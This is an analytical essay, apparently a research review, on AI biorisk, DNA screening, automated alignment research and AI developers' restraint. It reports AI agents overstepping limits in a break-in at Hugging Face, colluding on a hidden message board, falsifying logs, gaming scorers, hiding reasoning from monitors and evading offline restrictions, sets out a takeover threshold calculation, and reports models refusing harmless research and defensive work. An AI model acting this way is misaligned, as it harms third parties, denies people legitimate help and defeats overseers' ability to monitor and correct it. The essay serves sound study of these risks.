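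The AI models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters most for novices. SecureBio, which did this analysis with the think tank RAND, has some stake in the conclusion because it makes the written test whose results the trial seemed to contradict. A trial with 2026 models would provide much stronger evidence than a reanalysis of the old one.

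Newer models still have weaknesses in the laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked what the scientists should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge to do so. This weakness limits defenders who want AI to find a vaccine as much as it limits attackers.

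Developers' risk ratings have been more cautious than the trial would suggest. In May 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards. Dr. Web's *KI-Chefs fordern Gesetz gegen Biowaffen*, a German article from June 2026, reports that the model gave people about two and a half times as much help toward a biological weapon in the company's tests, and that OpenAI rates its coming models as "high" risk in biology. Google also added precautions in 2025, and Anthropic has kept tightening its own. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher asked Claude Opus 5.5 a harmless question about preparing patients' samples, and the model refused, with a notice that its greater ability called for stronger safeguards.

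These ratings and the trial conflict less than they seem to. Participants in the trial could use Opus 4, and Anthropic's factor of two and a half is just inside the interval that Hong and colleagues found. The companies also raised their precautions because they could no longer rule out that a model would help someone with little training, which a developer can reasonably say even while the average benefit to novices remains unclear. If developers waited for a trial to prove the danger, they would add safeguards too late for the models that caused it.

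### Screening orders for DNA

Building a virus from its genetic sequence usually requires synthetic DNA, which a fairly small number of companies make. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call DNA synthesis a "key choke point" because it turns digital designs into physical material. Companies that screen orders use software to compare each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff look into the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to fill it. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, companies began using such software voluntarily in the mid-2000s.

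Screening is the part of biosecurity most like software security, because a company can install an improved screening program in a day. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports a Microsoft-led test of how well this works when AI improves too. Working only on computers, the researchers used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants and checked whether screening programs would detect them. The programs missed anywhere from a large share of the variants to nearly all of them.

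The Microsoft team then worked with the makers to repair the programs. In a second trial, the updated programs caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. Nobody made the redesigned proteins, and the team said it was unclear how they would perform in reality, so Dr. Web's statement that they kept their function overstates the evidence. The danger may therefore have been smaller than the first result suggests.

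This case is encouraging for gradual strengthening. Researchers used AI to find a weakness in screening programs and closed most of it, without anyone having to take control of another laboratory. Programmers could repair these few programs much faster than volunteers have repaired thousands of open-source projects.

Screening is weaker against new threats because it works by finding similarities to known hazards. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous is a significant challenge. The mail-order proteins in Yudkowsky's example would presumably not resemble anything in a database. Better screening could do a lot to stop a person from using AI to copy a known pathogen, but it would be much less reliable against an AI that can invent new ones.

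### Who has to screen

Most screening so far has been voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, an executive at a company that makes DNA, calls the present system "largely an honor system."

Companies that screen orders bear costs and delays and sometimes turn customers away, and a competitor that skips screening may win the order. Dr. Web estimates that members of the main industry group, which have agreed to screen, have about 80% of the world's production capacity.

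The United States has the most detailed rules. In April 2024, the White House required researchers who buy synthetic DNA with federal funding to use suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after its deadline, and will take full effect in October 2027.

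Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, explain a new U.S. policy on buying synthetic DNA in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening programs verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also test the suppliers with mock attacks. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

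The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them still has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes a report in *Science* in which several experts raised other concerns. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

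A Senate bill from January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in favor of such a law, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. They also wanted suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed. Neither the Senate bill nor a similar House bill had become law by mid-November.

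The EU had no mandatory screening of DNA orders in June 2026, although its AI Act addresses biological risks from AI models. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. Economists were still studying mandatory screening there in February 2026, when AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cited a British cost-benefit analysis as a benchmark for the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes initiatives in the EU and Britain and argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

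That incentive does not reach suppliers with no such customers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and warns that buyers could turn to whichever country is most permissive. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the Active Site trial, wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It therefore seems to expect this work to take several more years.

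### Detection, vaccines and drugs

AI has begun to help with laboratory work that could lead to better medicines. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it designed more than 36,000 experiments over six months. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that this work cut the cost of making a standard test protein from $698 to $422 per gram. The saving was not due to the AI alone, since people chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty doubted that biologists would ever be able to do without laboratory experiments.

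Researchers have also used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes 16 such designs from Stanford University and the Arc Institute that worked in the laboratory. A Californian laboratory says it has given one patient a virus of this kind, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. A treatment that hospitals could use in an epidemic is still a long way off.

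AI-assisted detection of outbreaks is at an earlier stage. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection (Homeland Security Newswire, *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*). Even an accurate model would need samples collected from patients, sewage or airports before an outbreak has spread widely.

Britain has made the largest commitment of this kind. In October 2026, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on early detection, vaccines and treatments. The announcement, reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, promises £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as credits for using their models. Credits can speed up design and analysis, but they don't pay for clinical trials or factories. The government also set aside £65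 million for surveillance and countermeasures. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the government had yet to explain how the lab would operate.

Biosecurity laboratories take years to build. In June 2025, Britain announced a £1 billion National Biosecurity Centre, with laboratories for detecting dangerous diseases early. Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm* reports that the centre is expected to open in the 2033–34 financial year.

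| Defense | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| DNA screening by the main suppliers | In use, mostly voluntary |
| Screening updated for AI-designed proteins | In use |
| US screening rule for federally funded buyers | Issued, in full force from October 2027 |
| US screening rule for all suppliers | Proposed in Congress |
| AI-designed viruses against bacteria | Laboratory results and one claimed patient |
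| AI identification of engineered pathogens | Claimed by a start-up |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Funded, details still to come |
| UK National Biosecurity Centre | Due to open in 2033–34 |

### Slow defenses and fast followers

Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by about four to eight months in general ability. If the lag in biology is similar, by January 2026 open-weight models could do anything the leading models could do in May 2025, when the White House ordered new screening rules. Those rules will take full effect 21 months after that and will apply only to buyers with federal funding.

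The models in the Active Site trial are no longer far ahead of models anyone can download. In US government tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable in April 2026 as GPT-5, which participants could use only in the trial's last two weeks. An expert gave DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models 85% and Claude Opus 5 75% on the harmless question that Opus 5.5 refused, according to bede.im. One question scored by one judge is very weak evidence, but the example shows how a developer's refusals can hinder honest researchers without restricting models that other companies have published.

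Defenses that work whatever model an attacker uses therefore matter more as open-weight models improve. They don't have to be perfect, and governments could make up for one weakening barrier by strengthening another. In an invented example, the difficulty of laboratory work stops 90% of would-be attackers and screening stops half of the rest, so 5% succeed. If better AI advice means that laboratory work stops only 50%, then 25% succeed, and screening would have to stop 90% of those who reach it to bring the figure back to 5%. The example treats the obstacles as independent, which real ones are not. Better AI advice can reach everyone in a day, but it may call for a change in screening that takes years of rulemaking.

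The evidence on defense is less favorable to gradual strengthening in biology than in software. Nearly everything that could protect people from an unfamiliar virus is still being researched, budgeted for or built, and more capable AI would remove only some of the delay. This is a reason to be moderately less confident that defenses will keep up with each new generation of models. The evidence that attackers can already use AI to exploit this gap is much weaker, since the one large trial found no clear benefit to novices. But that trial tested models from mid-2025. If a repeat with 2026 models found a large benefit, it would mean that novices' lack of expertise, which people were relying on for protection, was mostly no longer a barrier.

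Biological defenses would still be necessary after a pivotal act. If one developer stopped everyone else from building new AI, people could still get biological advice from the open-weight models they already had. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate, and that advice applies to both a pivotal act and gradual strengthening.

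## Whether AI strong enough to help is safe enough to use

Better AI could speed up software repairs, vaccine design and alignment research if people can use it safely. Yudkowsky doubts that they can once it is strong enough to matter. In *AGI Ruin* he compares an AI able to protect the world to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the design that keeps it stable. Christiano expected AIs to do a lot of useful work before any of them could overpower people. Both could find support in events from the summer of 2026, when some AI agents proved good at correcting other models' faults and about 700 others took part in breaking into a company's servers.

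### Claude as an alignment researcher

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research on their own. The test covered ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants).

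For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. It then used the method to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and started again. The copies could read one another's results. The score came from this formula:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

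A model that rises from 60% to 90% on a test has closed 75% of its gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalizes unevenness. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps scores 43%, where an ordinary average would give 63%. If a method leaves any one test unimproved, it scores zero. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. A second AI read the code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied a stronger model's answers.

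Anthropic, whose fellowship program hosted the work, reports that Claude found methods that reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also improved results on tests Claude had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, Claude's best method beat the best human idea, and Claude took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Claude cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

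Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while Claude could revise its methods all day. Claude's result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the top score in a large group is usually partly due to luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average.

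The human baseline was also weak for some failures. For three of the seven, no human idea improved every test without damaging the model's general abilities. Anthropic contrasts Claude's 85% on deception with 20% for people, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The study is strong evidence that AI can search cheaply through many promising methods, but much weaker evidence that it is a better researcher than an experienced person who can also run experiments.

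Another trial in the study comes closer to what gradual strengthening requires, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same automated audit that produced these figures, so they probably overstate how well it did. The step up between the two models was also small, at 2 points on the Epoch index, or less than two months' progress at the recent rate.

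### Research that is harder to check

All of this work had a score to improve. But nobody has a test for a failure that no one has noticed yet, or for whether a safety method will still work on a much stronger AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on these questions could contain serious errors that neither people nor AIs spot, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. The developer would then release a misaligned model while confident that it was safe.

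Harder failures may also take longer to study. Chen and colleagues point out that some may appear only when an agent works for days. If each of their 150 trials had taken three days instead of half an hour of training, five copies of Claude would have needed about 90 days to finish. The researchers worry that alignment research will fall behind work on capabilities, where developers get results sooner.

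Claude also cheated in some attempts. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 (2.4%), and in most of these Claude re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues reported none of the methods from these 39 attempts. The monitor caught these attempts largely because Claude tended to write down what it was doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.

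### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing cheated on a far larger scale. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. To see what its models could do, OpenAI tested them without many of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. It launched tens of thousands of agents starting July 7 and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

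The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up or joined an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

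Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to examine their records and reject answers obtained in unintended ways. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this scorer. OpenAI had never included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

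The agents' reasoning, which OpenAI records as they work, shows that many of them recognized the attack as outside their task. One wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused and left, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment that might help the others.

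Wijk and colleagues also found false entries in about 7% of the records they examined, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The ones they saw were small, obvious attempts to fool the scorer, not people. But people use the same records to see what an agent has done, and more thorough falsification would have been harder to notice.

Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, when agents gained administrator control of part of its own research systems. It linked that activity to Hugging Face a day later. An OpenAI team had seen signs of a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know what those signs meant.

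OpenAI had not switched on its usual monitors of agents' reasoning for these tests, but says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. These are OpenAI's own findings, made after the attack, but they suggest that it could have prevented the attack with safeguards it already had.

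### Other agents that overstepped

OpenAI's agents had other targets besides Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists a German coding forum, a service that distributes Ruby programs and Australia's public health insurance system among the places they broke into. They also targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in more than 50 cases posted users' images to photo-sharing sites.

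Other companies' agents have misbehaved in similar ways. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving these agents. Anthropic disclosed that summer that Claude had cheated in research by extracting hidden test answers from a remote service and reporting only its best results. This kind of reward hacking therefore does not depend on one company's training methods, though the attack on Hugging Face was unusually large.

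By September, OpenAI had become much quicker at noticing an escape, but its barriers still failed to prevent one. In July, the agents had used their second message board for 11 days before OpenAI began to stop them. On September 20, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and consulted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

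### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in early September, it said the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more likely to stay within what users had authorized. But the newsletter Transformer pointed out that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and was very good at recognizing when it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to launch unauthorized attacks in a simulation.

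Its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in OpenAI's tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, went beyond the limits of a task without asking, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and OpenAI dropped the release planned for October.

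The model had improved in one respect. It was less "lazy", OpenAI's word for giving up before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. This is a problem for using AI in defense, because a hospital with a difficult software repair needs an agent that won't quit at the first obstacle, but an agent that never gives up may take a password it needs from somebody else's computer. OpenAI had yet to establish what caused the problem, and it is unclear how much worse the model was because the press accounts give no rates.

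### Learning from failures people survive

People survived all of these failures and learned from them. OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning in every test of this kind with its stronger models. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. It found the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra through testing, before any customer used the model. Christiano expected developers to find and correct faults in roughly this way as their systems improved.

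The agents that broke into Hugging Face had the skills that defenders want. They found unknown flaws, divided up the work and kept going for days. Developers can't give a model the ability to find flaws for repair without also giving it the ability to find them for attack. Yudkowsky made the same argument when he wrote that a system able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

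The investigation depended on an AI that nobody could fully trust. Wijk and colleagues had three people and six days to go through more than a thousand very long records, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although copies of that model had joined the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to accept the attacking agents' view of what they were doing. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies from it but were not confident that they would have detected any. They still judged that they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI.

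Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff turned to Z.ai's open-weight model only after Anthropic's models had refused much of the work because of their safety restrictions. Refusals that stop attackers can also stop defenders who need to examine the attackers' code, so a model that is safe to offer to everyone may be of little help in an emergency. Giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic has done in stages, partly solves this problem.

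### What changes when an AI could win

Neither the useful research nor the break-in shows what an AI would do if it could overpower people. Its good behavior in training would have to carry over to a situation where it had options that weaker AIs lacked.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Take an AI whose goals conflict with people's and which does whatever it expects to serve those goals best. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should make the attempt only when

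chance of success × value of success > value of continuing to cooperate

If an AI would get a tenth as much from cooperating as from a successful takeover, it has no reason to attempt one until its chance of success exceeds 10%. Over several years, successive models' chances might rise smoothly from 1% to 9%, and all of them would behave well. The next model, with a 12% chance, would attempt a takeover. Researchers who had plotted the earlier models' behavior would have seen no trend toward this.

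An aligned AI would also have behaved well throughout those years, so researchers cannot tell from good behavior whether their AI is aligned. They could offer the AI a fake opportunity to take over, but a model that recognizes tests, as Astra often does, may not act on it. A real opportunity would be the first critical try. But real AIs may not calculate like this, and researchers may learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

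The July attack doesn't settle the matter in Yudkowsky's favor either. Those agents took large risks for the sake of a test score and wrote out their plans where OpenAI could read them. An AI waiting for a chance to take power would have done neither. Impossible tasks and missing safeguards also contributed, and OpenAI can change both. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, a question METR wants future investigations to answer. The attack does show that ordinary training can produce agents that knowingly exceed their limits to reach a goal. If a much stronger AI kept that tendency, it would be dangerous even without wanting power, because controlling people might help it complete its task.

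Christiano replies that researchers can study such problems in advance. Problems may also appear without anyone trying to produce them, as when agents falsified their records in July. *AGI Ruin* predicted that many such problems would not appear naturally so early, so the July case is mild evidence for Christiano. It is only mild because Yudkowsky said "many", not "all", and thought some problems might return after a first repair. The regression from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra looks a little like such a return, although OpenAI could see it happening.

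Studying problems in advance also helps only if developers act on what they see. OpenAI's staff had a warning in late May, and the attack came in July. In a faster-moving emergency, the leading developer's entire lead might be six weeks.

The fourth crux is whether AI becomes useful for defense and alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. The evidence moderately favors Christiano. Claude can already improve other models' behavior, and Mythos Preview helped Mozilla repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox, while no AI has come close to overpowering humanity. This counts against the idea that only a lethally powerful AI could give significant help. There has been no real test of Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that no safe AI could help enough to stop a later dangerous one. The generation of models that began to help can also break into companies and mislead users, so the period in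 which AI is both very useful and reasonably safe may be short, or may need far stricter supervision than OpenAI had in July. Christiano's case would be much stronger if AIs doing research discovered a serious alignment failure that nobody had yet built a test for, and people could confirm both the failure and the remedy.

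## What developers have done with a lead

A developer with a useful AI has to decide what to do before others catch up. Critch reported in 2022 that no successful laboratory planned a pivotal act, and he argued that a laboratory planning one would drive its rivals to race. Karnofsky hoped that careful developers could agree to slow down. What AI companies have said and done since then is fairly good evidence on each of these points except Critch's argument about racing.

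### What companies say a lead is for

None of the laboratories Critch had in mind in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) has announced a plan to shut down other companies' projects by force. The closest is a proposal for governments in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped its adversaries would eventually prefer joining to competing.

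Amodei's coalition would not carry out a pivotal act, because all its members, including any careless company in California, could keep building AI. But a government outside the coalition might find it as threatening as a pivotal act. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote Amodei's remark that, because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

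Two years later, Amodei put more weight on caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he wants democratic governments and companies to control the pace together, and the United States to work with China on safety. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition spreads them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them.

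OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo on November 30, 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, they proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people an AI may be, and warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control. Someone who accepts that warning would have little reason to trust a superintelligence with a pivotal act.

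These statements support Critch's report only weakly, since a company planning to attack its competitors would be unlikely to say so. But he expected such plans to leak when people changed jobs. Three safety employees whom OpenAI fired have publicly criticized the company over its promises to outside evaluators, and a plan to attack rivals would have been a much bigger story.

### Sabotage between states

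*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments might react to a dangerous lead even if no company plans to misuse it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later took charge of AI at Meta, wrote the paper.

They expected states to threaten sabotage against any AI project that came close to dominance. A country that alone had superhuman AI scientists would, they thought, develop weapons its rivals couldn't match, perhaps even ones that defeated nuclear deterrence, and the rivals could not trust a promise never to use them. Rivals could also act against such a project, because large data centers are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

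They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and wanted to make it more predictable. Each state would tell the others which activities it would not tolerate, begin with mild interference, and accept some inspection of its own data centers. They most wanted to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without people.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage from a lead of only months. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that a recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Abecassis, of MIRI's governance team, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years. MAIM therefore depends on a recursion being fast enough to leave rivals far behind but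 slow enough for their spies to notice and their governments to act.

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues argued that threats might not deter a determined state, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, while continuing would keep some chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and might choose less risky methods. They also thought that rivals would prefer a deal that let each side see and disrupt the other's projects. Such a deal is their best answer to Rehman, because a state that stops gets something in return if its rival stops too.

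MIRI's governance team had rated a world of mutual sabotage threats as having a high risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the danger is serious but blame the race to build superintelligence, which they think would lead to sabotage with or without their proposals. Their closest precedent is American action against Iran's nuclear program, so MAIM remains mostly a prediction. If the prediction is correct, a company preparing a pivotal act should expect a foreign state to attack it before the act is ready. Christiano also thought states would see such a company as a threat to their existence.

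### Racing without a pivotal-act plan

AI companies have raced one another, though no one has declared a plan for a pivotal act. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

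Anthropic's strategy may add to that pressure. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that by racing to build superintelligence while promoting good practices, Anthropic encourages others to do both. He thinks its practices are far too weak to make up for the added racing. Amodei grants that leading the field speeds it up, but says a leader can also do more to pull others toward better practices. A company can therefore help cause a race even if it sincerely rejects pivotal acts.

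This makes Critch's advice less valuable but doesn't refute him, because he didn't claim that plans for pivotal acts were the only cause of racing. A proper test would need a laboratory that openly planned a pivotal act, so that people could see whether its rivals raced harder in response.

If companies are already moving almost as fast as their chips and staff allow, such a plan could not speed them up much, but it could still frighten them or their governments into theft or sabotage. Critch's warning about fear has therefore held up somewhat better than his warning about racing, although neither has been tested directly.

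### Holding back alone

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its best-known promise of restraint, a commitment in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Since the leading companies are often only weeks apart, the new promise may seldom apply when it is most needed. Advocates of a pivotal act expected this kind of retreat from careful developers.

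Anthropic was also holding back its most capable model, Mythos, at the time. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic held it back for four months. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Vetted defenders were using Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing during that period, and OpenAI did match the model on one test of simulated attacks.

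OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra were milder. In September it released the model to selected organizations first, with paying customers due to get it within days, and it blocked advanced hacking requests in the public version. These limits kept most people from using the model for advanced hacking but did little to slow the AI race.

OpenAI also paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations, halted outside cyber evaluations that summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it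 was confident in further safeguards. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions delayed both companies, and OpenAI also lost a product. They show that a developer will stop to repair a failure it has already seen, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would stop because of a danger it only suspected.

Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence on that point. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, mainly to align the model better and protect it from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress was inadequate. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers, and was moving more than 100 other employees, to safety and security work. Smaller experiments continued,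 which would make up for part of the lost time.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. A company could easily lose first place by falling that far behind, but the delay would use up only a small part of the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

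Outsiders cannot confirm the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. But Anthropic had told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement to them could have legal consequences, so it probably did postpone something. It kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has since paused the general release of new frontier models.

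Investors seemed unworried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though a change to a stock index required some funds to buy them that day.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. He recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. If researchers use the previous model while they wait, then

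time lost = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

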